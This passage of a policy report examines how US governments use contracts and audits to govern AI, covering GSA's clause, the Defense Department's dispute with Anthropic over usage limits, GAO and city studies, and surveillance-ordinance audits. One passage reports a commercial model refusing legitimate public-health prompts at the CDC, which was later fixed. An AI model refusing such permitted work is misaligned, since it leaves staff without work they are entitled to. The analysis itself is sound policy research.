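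The March draft had no cap, but it made suppliers liable only for terminations over the unbiased AI principles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap among the changes in the June draft, along with written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause. A supplier facing unlimited costs might raise its price or refuse to sell, so there was a reasonable case for some limit. But the limit weakens the threat in the contracts where removal is expensive.

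#### Existing contracts

Contracts already in force gain the clause only if the contracting officer asks for it and the supplier agrees. The process is faster for schedule contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule's terms in an update on November 6, 2026, and it usually asks existing schedule holders to accept such updates by modification. Suppliers that want to keep selling through the schedule have good reason to accept. For other contracts, an officer must remember to ask and have something to offer in return.

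The three current memoranda and the clause do best at putting duties into words and worst at assigning someone independent to check them:

| Text | Binding words | Checker | Information | Who hears of a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Bind the agency | The agency's own staff | Depends on the contract | Agency leaders, and OMB if it asks | Stop using the system |
| M-25-22 | Bind the supplier once in the contract | The agency's own staff | Testing and monitoring terms | No special route | Ordinary contract remedies |
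| M-26-04 | Bind the supplier once in the contract | The agency, helped by users' reports | Supplier's policies and model documents | The buying agency | Termination, with removal costs |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Bind the supplier and many subcontractors | Nobody named | Right to test, plus supplier notices | The contracting officer | Suspension at any time, or termination with capped costs |

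### "Any lawful Government purpose"

A buyer can also use contract terms to loosen a supplier's safety limits, as the March draft of the clause would have done. It gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Together with the precedence rule, these terms would have overridden an acceptable use policy that forbade, for example, some kinds of lawful surveillance.

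There was an ordinary reason to want a term like this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Public health staff need to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a filter designed for the general public may treat their questions as threats. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record of a later case suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

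The draft did not cover every kind of refusal. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, add separate software that detects and blocks them, or forbid them in a usage policy. Under the March text, suppliers would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Suppliers could therefore have kept refusals that came from training, but not those that came from a separate filter or a usage policy based on their own preferences. It might be hard to tell which of these had caused a particular refusal.

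The draft also let the two sides revise some of its paragraphs for an individual order, including the one that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. A supplier with a product the agency badly wanted might have negotiated its limits back in. The same flexibility covered privacy controls, data portability and notice of model changes, so an agency in a hurry could have given up its own protections in negotiation.

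GSA retreated on both points in June. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the revised draft no longer barred a system from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence. Will does not report that either term returned in the October changes. The final clause still overrides conflicting supplier terms, but without the ban on refusals, a supplier's use restrictions are much less likely to conflict with it.

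### The Defense Department and Anthropic

While GSA was revising its draft, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was in a public dispute over the same question. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its public one and allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

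That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new department-wide platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide the model without restrictions, or he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as sabotage.

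Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

Both sides' positions can be explained without assuming bad faith. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company, are accountable for military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues more practically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

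Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On surveillance, the company thought AI could do things that existing law was not written to address. That disagreement is mainly about whether the law already forbids the uses Anthropic feared. If it does, a contractual ban adds little, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" permits little that Anthropic objected to. If the law has gaps, the contract may be the only written limit on those uses.

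The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the source for most of this history, also describes how weak the limit was. It was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor directly see how the department used the model. The defence version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' private messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist. Of the five enforcement steps, the company had secured little beyond binding contract language.

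A limit on use needs continued monitoring, whereas an agreement to drop a limit mostly takes effect at signature. If the government gets its "any lawful use" clause, it doesn't need to audit the supplier every month to keep the benefit, though it may need to check that the model isn't refusing requests. Procurement conditions that loosen safety limits may therefore last longer than conditions that impose them, even if officials put equal effort into both.

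#### What the courts decided

The department used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The government had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

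On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow these uses, and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that the law is aimed at sabotage and hostile states, and does not fit a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

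On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. The two rulings leave the law unsettled. A buyer may clearly decline to purchase a model that comes with restrictions, but how far it may go in punishing the supplier depends, for now, on which statute it uses.

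#### Leaving a system already in use

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, which was part of Maven, a data platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. At first the department required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, while barring other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. In September the department's technology chief said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved elsewhere. In early October Prensa Libre carried a BBC report, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department had missed an end-of-August target because Claude was in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

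This is a partial counterexample to the lock-in argument, which predicts that buyers will seldom abandon a system they rely on every day. The department did so in about eight months, but it had a very large budget, orders from the president, and rival suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, that were ready to step in. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had not disrupted operations, though Palantir is a military contractor with an interest in saying so. A city with one supplier and no spare staff is in a very different position. Still, the episode suggests that some systems buyers call irreplaceable stay in use because nobody senior wants to replace them.

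A presidential memorandum in June bars other suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves. This solves a real problem for the armed forces with AI as a service, since an update could break a system in the middle of an operation. It also means that a supplier that discovers a forbidden use can complain or go to court, but cannot use the fastest remedy, which is to switch off the model itself.

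### Should contracts regulate AI?

Procurement lawyers and civil liberties groups disagree about how much of this belongs in contracts, and part of the dispute is over what a contract can define. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the unbiased AI language from GSA's clause with "Hallelujah". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), she calls the requirement unworkable technically and as a contract term, though the executive order behind it limits how much GSA can change. The final clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. A court or contracting officer could more easily assess what a supplier did to meet that standard than decide whether its model is neutral.

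The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worries that officials will interpret that phrase differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the pared-back clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to pressure a supplier. An official with a broad right to test and the power to suspend at any time can catch a dangerous fault early, but can also punish a supplier for answers the administration dislikes.

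Tillipman has a more favorable view of the parts of the clause that protect government data. She had proposed a test for deciding which records of an agency's use of AI deserve protection, and the final definition resembles it. Under that definition, a record is covered if it exists because the government used the model and if it reveals how the government works, alone or combined with other records. A contract can protect such data well because the two sides can define the data in writing. The agency also has a motive to check that the supplier complies, since it has its own secrets to lose if the supplier misuses the data.

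Contractors told GSA that some duties were hard to pass down the supply chain, especially to developers who publish their models' weights. Such a developer may not know that a government supplier uses its model, and the two have no contract to which the duties could be added. GSA responded by exempting fully open models, whose code and data are also public, from the foreign-control requirements that contractors must pass down, but it did not exempt models that publish only their weights. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, said that parts of the final clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government. If enough companies stay away, government buyers will have fewer alternatives and will be less able to threaten to switch suppliers.

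The lawyers Michelle Ramsden and Jason Loring summed up their view of the June draft in the title of their 2026 paper, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*. The October text made the duties even clearer, but the same agencies still have to test systems, read notices and follow up with subcontractors.

Supporters of regulation by contract can fairly answer many of these complaints. Congress has been slow to write rules for AI, and agencies have to sign contracts in the meantime. GSA also changed its clause substantially after two rounds of public comment, including more than 75 responses over the summer, so the process was more open than a private negotiation. A statute would give more people a say, but it might take years and still depend on agencies for enforcement.

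The harder problem is that people harmed by an AI system usually cannot enforce the contract. If a supplier mishandles an agency's data, the agency is harmed and can seek a remedy itself. If a model wrongly ranks a claimant as likely to be committing fraud, the agency may not know, may suffer little harm and may want to keep the tool. The claimant did not sign the contract and usually cannot sue for its breach. She may have other rights, such as an appeal against the decision, but she depends on an official to enforce the clause, and that official may never hear of her case.

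## What officials who buy AI report

Usually only the officials who bought an AI system can say why a required condition was left out of the contract. Two studies have asked them. GAO's April 2026 review covers purchases at four federal agencies, and *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff in seven US cities. Most of the failures officials described came at the first enforcement step, because nobody had put the condition in binding terms and the supplier therefore had no obligation to meet it.

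### Whom the researchers asked

GAO's auditors examined four purchases at the Defense Department, four at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They also spoke to the Commerce Department, mostly about its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

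GAO's auditors found their cases through public lists of federal AI uses, news reports and a classified list of more than 200 defence activities. The sample can't be generalised, and an AI feature added to an office program in an update would probably not appear on any of those lists. GAO kept the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, then checked that each one was an issue at all five. A problem attributed to "all five agencies" may therefore be one that some officials agreed existed but hadn't brought up themselves.

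Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. Eleven worked in IT departments, five in innovation offices, two in management and budget, and one in human resources. They included chief technology officers, privacy specialists and a director of procurement. Ten came from cities of more than 500,000 people and three from cities of under 200,000. The researchers began with their own contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in others, and seven of the eight cities they invited took part. A city whose staff know academics who study AI harms, and have permission to talk to them, probably takes those harms more seriously than most.

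Interviews like these are good evidence of officials' reasons and workarounds but poor evidence of how often anything happens. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal competition. They may well be right, but they relied on what 19 people remembered, not on a count of purchases. One employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues there said it had.

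### Conditions that nobody wrote

FEMA gave up post-award testing of its disaster-planning tool to meet a deadline. VA leaders told GAO that a new contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. An official facing that wait might reasonably prefer an untested tool now to a tested one in two years. DHS had retired FEMA's tool by February 2026, though the report does not give a reason.

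FEMA's contract for software that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images had a different gap. The agency had not obtained certain data rights when it signed, so it could not share the software's results with other federal agencies or the states. Officials said such sharing would be key to disaster recovery as AI took on a larger role.

Maven, the military's intelligence platform, had the same problem on a larger scale. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Developers worked in short cycles with weekly deliverables, but officials later found they could not hold suppliers to them because the contracts did not clearly require them. Officials have since added model performance measures to the terms for follow-on contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger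 ones. This fits the theory that a buyer regains bargaining power when a contract ends, but Maven's managers first had to notice the gap and be in a position to buy again.

GSA never set a requirement for the chatbot in its maintenance software. GAO sees an advantage in unrequested additions because agencies get new features sooner, but it warns that purchases without AI terms can lead to unexpected costs and model drift. If the chatbot gave staff bad advice about a boiler, the contract would contain no accuracy standard for the contracting officer to cite.

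The standard clauses available to officials were sometimes outdated. At VA, the team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims found the department's security language too old to protect veterans' information, and began writing its own. The team wanted standard wording for the whole government. The GSA clause of October 2026 now provides this for some language models.

After harms appeared in use, three of the city staff whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city, struggling to reach its supplier, found that its contract entitled it to no more than five support calls. That contract did include a written condition on support, but the condition protected the supplier. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system.

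### Purchases that bypass formal solicitation

Most advice on buying AI responsibly assumes a formal competition. In a competition run by one of the seven cities, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three suppliers to give demonstrations. A city can add a question about bias to the request for proposals, or a right to audit to the resulting contract, but neither affects purchases made without a competition.

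The simplest way around the procurement process is to spend very little. Cities let staff use a government purchasing card for anything below a certain price, often without telling the procurement or IT departments. Olivia, a procurement director (the interviewees chose their own pseudonyms), explained that these thresholds use price to measure risk. That works for office chairs, but an AI tool can cost almost nothing and still handle sensitive information. One city piloted a generative AI tool for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and Adrian, an IT leader, worried that it could expose residents' information and official business to the supplier.

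Gifts and free subscriptions avoid the price threshold. Johnson and colleagues mention that the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a philanthropic donation. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares current AI offers to the federal government with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave it after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, and warns that such offers carry a cost. A buyer who gets a product for free also cannot use the most ordinary remedy, withholding payment.

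Cities, like states, also "piggyback" on other governments' contracts, usually without renegotiating the terms. Staff also described suppliers with existing contracts adding AI features to software in daily use and refusing to let the city opt out.

The Defense Department can use "other transaction agreements" to pay for research and prototypes without following most of the federal purchasing regulation. In July 2025 it signed four of them with leading AI companies, including Anthropic. They can be quicker than normal contracts, and they attract firms that dislike government accounting rules or worry about their intellectual property. But they do not always contain the protections that a normal contract includes by default, so officials have to remember to add them. GAO had already warned that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

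Some cities had closed off parts of these routes. Mari, a senior IT manager, said her city centrally reviews anything involving a company, including donations. Hana's city built its AI review into the online system staff already used for purchases, so that requests for AI would be hard to miss. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews separate from the formal competition. These reviews can keep out a free tool, which a model contract clause cannot. They have less effect on the tools they approve, because the city usually still has to accept the supplier's terms of use.

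### What suppliers would not disclose

Staff who asked suppliers for information often failed to get it. Several cities used the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a questionnaire about a system's training data, testing and performance, and what the supplier did about fairness. Many suppliers refused to complete it or to answer similar questions in a request for proposals. Staff told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers would not say whether training data included copyrighted material, whether the city's own data would train their models, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Some contracts already in force led to worse disputes, in which suppliers denied cities access to data about the cities' own residents and employees.

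The problem extends beyond cities with small budgets. An Air Force office complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of a later GAO report.

Suppliers usually gave intellectual property as their reason. This is a strong argument for withholding a model's weights, since anyone who obtains them can run a copy, and for withholding a list of training data, which may show a competitor how the company got its results. It is much weaker for an error rate. Knowing that a system makes twice as many mistakes about older claimants might help a rival win the next contract, but it would not help the rival build a system. It is also hard to see what secret a supplier would reveal by saying whether it will train its products on a city's data, which is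 the city's property.

Cost may be another reason, although the city staff did not report suppliers citing it. To break down accuracy by age or race, a supplier needs test cases labelled by age or race, which it may not have or be legally able to collect. A small contract might not cover the cost of this work, particularly if every city sends a different questionnaire. Federal suppliers have raised similar burdens, and a GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had revised its clause partly to cut duplicate compliance work. A company that built its product on someone else's model may not know the answers, and some companies have bad results they would rather not publish. The researchers did not interview suppliers, so they could not tell how much each reason mattered.

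When a supplier refuses to disclose how a system works, the buyer can sometimes test the system instead. OMB's M-25-22 memo, for example, directs agencies to run independent tests on data the supplier cannot see. Such tests measure the error rate without revealing the model's inner workings, but they require a trial before purchase and someone who can design the test.

When a supplier refused a city's request, the city's response depended largely on who had the authority to reject the purchase. Rebecca worked for a city whose council had made an AI review compulsory. When a supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere had no such power, and Johnson and colleagues found that many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Federal buyers can also reject products.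 The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software with annual licence fees of about $300,000 per combat vehicle, or more than $500 million in total.

Cities found it harder to drop a product once they were using it. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But six interviewees described struggling to switch off AI features in software that their cities relied on, such as office programs. These anecdotes fit the prediction that buyers act on a problem when the product is easy to replace and otherwise put up with it.

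Some suppliers were evasive, but one that made autonomous drones was open about where its technology performed badly, and the city changed its use policy to keep the drones out of those places. The disclosure led to a condition on the buyer, and the supplier stood to lose only a few flights.

### Too few people who can judge the answers

Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers. The VA team buying software for benefit claims struggled to set useful criteria for choosing a supplier. The DHS team responsible for a system that detects unusual network activity relied on experts to oversee the supplier after award. It had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and its work fell behind. Even with experts, testing is difficult. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal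 tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems vary so much.

In the cities, the shortage often meant that staff did not know what to ask. One team bought an AI chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that it would give residents wrong information. Johnson and colleagues heard that several suppliers said little about a system unless asked. Other staff knew what to ask but could not interpret the answers. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said that her department asks suppliers for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, but nobody there can tell whether a value is good enough. Suppliers also calculated their figures on their own private data, so she could not compare them between companies.

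Research on British councils found much the same. *Buying AI* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, compares 16 pieces of guidance and legislation that apply when a council buys AI. The researchers found no clear, comprehensive or consistent account of how to buy it in the public interest, according to National Technology News' *Local government needs more support on AI procurement, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute then carried out qualitative research with buyers and suppliers for *Spending wisely* (2024).

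*AI experts call for national guidance on local authority procurement* (TransportXtra) reports research which found that councils knew much less than industry about how AI works and what it produces, so their buyers struggled to judge suppliers' claims. Councils also did not have a clear picture of where they were already using AI. A few large suppliers held most of the power in the market, which limited choice and contributed to lock-in. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for a national taskforce to help (Say, 2024, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for national taskforce for local government AI procurement*). British councils work under different procurement law and guidance from American cities but make similar complaints, which suggests that the market and public-sector staffing cause these problems more than American rules do.

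Staffing decisions cause some of the shortage. In October 2026 GAO published a separate report on the Defense Department's "Responsible AI" program, which aims to make the department's AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running the program had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation.

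Agencies with more resources managed better. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' chatbots, and repeats the same tests on the models over time. This lets it see whether performance is declining and whether a new version justifies a higher price. Maven's managers assembled computer scientists, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers to advise on its contracts. In the cities, an innovation leader called Hugo welcomed running his own evaluations, partly because it taught his staff about AI. Cities that leave testing to the supplier save staff time but lose that training.

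### Lessons that stay with one team

Experts are expensive, but an agency can partly make up for a shortage of them by writing down what its staff have learned. GAO found that the Defense Department, DHS, VA and GSA did not do this systematically, because their policies didn't require it. Officials at all four agencies said they had worked out on their own how to buy AI and would have liked to learn from others.

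FEMA staff had noticed that the damage-assessment software had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the supplier but made no record of either weakness. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, and a team responding to a disaster elsewhere could have used the software without knowing about these problems. DHS reported in February 2026 that it had retired this system too. VA officials decided that a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. They dropped it and, like FEMA, did not document what they had learned, although VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

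GAO asked each of the four agencies to require staff to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a repository run by GSA. All four agreed. In the replies GAO published, DHS promised to update its purchasing guide by July 31, 2026, and VA set a target of August 1. GSA said it had a plan and the Defense Department only concurred; neither gave a date. GAO listed all four recommendations as open in spring 2026, before either deadline. Sharing lessons would not itself add conditions to a contract, but it would let later buyers see which ones earlier buyers had missed.

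### Conditions written and not enforced

Far fewer of the officials' accounts concern a condition that was written down but not enforced. The clearest come from cities where reviewers found that a supplier had not met the city's standards, but the purchase went ahead anyway. The findings were available, but the process failed at the last two enforcement steps because the reviewers had no authority to stop a purchase and the people with that authority did not use it.

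The Defense Department's Responsible AI program had written commitments but not enough people or meetings to carry them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort, many of them assigned to individual services and agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of them were unfinished as of April 2026. The working council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that gap that the council could have helped with. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet. The department agreed to write one and to address the staffing shortage.

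The same report includes a survey of ten parts of the department, each about one AI system. The survey separates the two kinds of failure fairly well. Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, so the principles never became requirements for those systems. Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. EconoTimes also reports GAO's caution that ten cases cannot show how widespread these findings are. Respondents who expect monitoring may turn out to be wrong.

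A written condition can go unenforced for years when it is unclear who should check it. Hana's department wanted to know whether a gunshot detection system it had bought was still working well. The supplier provided no evaluations or advice on how to do one, so the department devised its own measures. Four of the 19 city interviewees described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought suppliers should be responsible for monitoring and audits. A supplier knows its product and has the staff to evaluate it, but it also has a motive to leave out unfavourable results. Johnson and colleagues argue that cities should do most of this work, but acknowledge that many cities doubt they have the capacity.

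These studies do not show that leaving conditions out of contracts is a bigger problem than failing to enforce them. GAO's April review covered how agencies bought AI and what made it difficult, but it did not test whether suppliers had kept their promises. It is also easier for an official to admit that a predecessor left out a clause than that she never enforced one. Even a candid official can report only the breaches she knows about, and if nobody has tested the system since it was installed, she may believe the supplier is complying.

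## What audits of surveillance ordinances found

Auditors can find breaches that officials don't know about, and some US cities have written audits into their surveillance ordinances. San Francisco and Seattle have had these laws long enough for auditors to compare what departments promised with what they did after approval. New York's law is weaker, and the inspector general for its police has also reviewed it.

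### How the ordinances work

San Francisco passed its Acquisition of Surveillance Technology Ordinance in June 2019. It covers software and devices designed mainly to collect, keep, process or share information about people, from licence plate readers to web-scraping tools, and exempts 17 types of technology, such as emergency dispatch systems. San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) describes the steps as they stood until December 2024:

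1. The department writes an impact report, which explains what information the technology will gather and how the department will use it.
2. The Committee on Information Technology (COIT), which guides the city's technology decisions, turns the impact report into a draft use policy. It recommends that the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, adopt, change or reject the draft.
3. The department and COIT post both documents online at least 30 days before the Board considers them, so that the public can comment.
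4. The Board votes. To approve, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil rights and liberties. The policy then becomes law.
5. The department reports every year on how it used the technology, what data it collected and whether the technology worked.
6. Anyone harmed by a violation can complain in writing. If the city hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, that person can sue, and the city has to pay the court costs.

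Technology that the city already owned also needed a policy. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department can use a technology without one, but it must stop within seven days and report to the Board within 60 days.

All of these duties fall on the department, not the supplier. The ordinance sets one requirement for purchasing. Before starting to buy any information technology, a department must certify to the city's contracting office that it has checked whether the ordinance applies and whether an approved policy covers the purchase.

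Seattle's law, last revised in 2018, also requires an impact report and a council vote. The department may then use the technology only as the report describes, and any material change needs another vote. The law differs from San Francisco's mainly in oversight. In Seattle, the Office of Inspector General for Public Safety must review police technology each year, and the City Auditor must review everything else. San Francisco's law requires its Controller to audit compliance each year but assigns nobody to monitor it between audits.

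### The San Francisco audit

San Francisco's Controller is the city's chief financial officer and auditor. For the Controller's October 2025 report, auditors used two convenience (non-random) samples. To test the approval steps, they took one technology from each of 11 of the 22 departments with approved policies. To test the yearly reports, they took one technology from each of 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021 and read the reports for 2022 and 2023. Neither sample can show how common a fault is across the city. Both also leave out departments that never got a policy approved, which probably comply least.

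The most serious finding, which did not rely on sampling, was that 31 technologies that predated the law still had no approved use policy by August 2024, when the city had 53 approved policies. Departments were supposed to submit policies for all 31 by December 27, 2019. Twenty-two of the technologies belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

COIT blamed its own thin staffing, the varied capacity of departments and the pandemic. The explanation is plausible, since COIT received no new money for the ordinance and gave the job to one full-time employee. But the ordinance also lets a department keep using an existing technology until the Board approves or rejects a policy for it, so a department can avoid the risk of refusal by submitting nothing. An overstretched department will also tend to put off a policy it can operate without.

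Departments did better with the yearly reports, submitting them on time for all 12 sampled technologies, but some of the reports contained almost no information. In its report on its drones, the Fire Department stated only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The homelessness department wrote that its security cameras had been effective but gave no data. The police reported how many alerts their gunshot detection system had produced but not how many were real, whereas San José, in its equivalent report, classed 64% of alerts as genuine gunfire.

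Contract theory predicts this pattern, because a clerk can check a date in seconds but must think hard to judge a report's quality. The missing policies fit the prediction less well, because anyone could count them and they still stayed missing for five years. Even a duty that is easy to check can lapse if nobody is assigned to check it and the department loses nothing by ignoring it.

Most of the sampled departments also skipped some steps in the approval process, such as posting documents on their own websites. The auditors did not think this mattered much, because the Board's ordinary legislative process already made the proposals public.

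The auditors were more worried about emergencies and complaints. The police had posted six reports on emergency use, four on time, one eight days late and one 45 days late. No other department had posted any, and the auditors did not establish whether those departments had used surveillance technology in emergencies without reporting it. Complaint reporting has a similar weakness, because each department investigates allegations against itself and describes its response in its own report. If it leaves a complaint out, neither the Board nor COIT has any way to know.

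That leaves lawsuits as the main outside check. In June 2023 Secure Justice, an advocacy group, wrote to the police alleging that the department had missed the deadlines for its policies and impact reports, and it sued in July 2024. Lawsuits are well suited to missing policies because outsiders can see that they are missing. Someone whose location the police had tracked in breach of an approved policy would probably never find out, and so could not give the written notice that the law requires before a suit.

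### How San Francisco loosened its law

The city had changed the law twice by the time the audit came out. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use body-worn cameras and drones that follow vehicles without a Board-approved policy, even when they run facial recognition on the drones' video. New public surveillance cameras need only the police chief's authorisation. The police can also try out any new technology for a year before proposing a policy, and keep using it until the Board decides.

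The one-year trial extends to new police technology an arrangement that had already worked badly for old technology. The police must submit a policy when the year ends, but they were also supposed to submit the 22 missing policies in 2019. Once officers have used a tool for a year, the Board has to decide whether to take it away rather than whether to acquire it, and the switching cost makes a vote against the tool much harder to win.

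In December 2024 the Board changed the procedure. COIT no longer has to receive impact reports and write the use policies, and departments now submit one combined report on all their technologies every two years instead of a yearly report on each. This removed some duplication, and departments that write fewer reports might write better ones, but they could also give each technology much less space.

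The auditors mainly recommended matching oversight to risk. Under the ordinance, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The District Attorney and the Sheriff, who are county officers under California law, have exempted 26 and 22 technologies respectively through letters stating that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors thought the city was probably wasting effort on harmless tools while failing to oversee some dangerous ones. They suggested a confidential review for sensitive tools.

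The Board of Supervisors rejected this recommendation, and the auditors recorded it as contested. The Board replied that COIT had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for equity and consistency. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. There is still a decent argument for the Board's position, because someone has to sort technologies into risk levels, and a department that wants a tool quickly has a motive to call it low-risk. Federal agencies face the same temptation when they decide whether their own AI is high-impact.

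The City Administrator, who oversees COIT, accepted the other five recommendations. In September 2025 the office designated COIT to set standards for departments and promised to decide by June 1, 2026 whether COIT had enough staff. COIT set a deadline of September 30, 2026 for the guidance the auditors had requested on what a useful report contains.

### New York's law without a vote

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and invite comments, but it does not require a City Council vote. The inspector general for the police, in the city's Department of Investigation, audits compliance.

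The inspector general's first assessment, in November 2022, found that the police had largely published what the act required. But the department had grouped related technologies under single policies and used general language, which made it hard to tell which rules applied to a particular tool. Vague wording also weakens later audits, since an auditor can seldom show that anyone broke a rule that allows almost everything. The Council closed one of these gaps in 2025, about five years after passing the act, by amending it to require a separate policy for each technology.

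### Seattle's regular reviews

Seattle has named reviewers, so it is a better test of whether checking after approval makes conditions hold. *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025), by two of the City Auditor's staff, examined the traffic cameras that the Seattle Department of Transportation uses to watch major roads. The department failed on four of the six points the law requires auditors to assess: camera use, data sharing, data protection, and effects on civil liberties. It passed on tracking costs and handling complaints.

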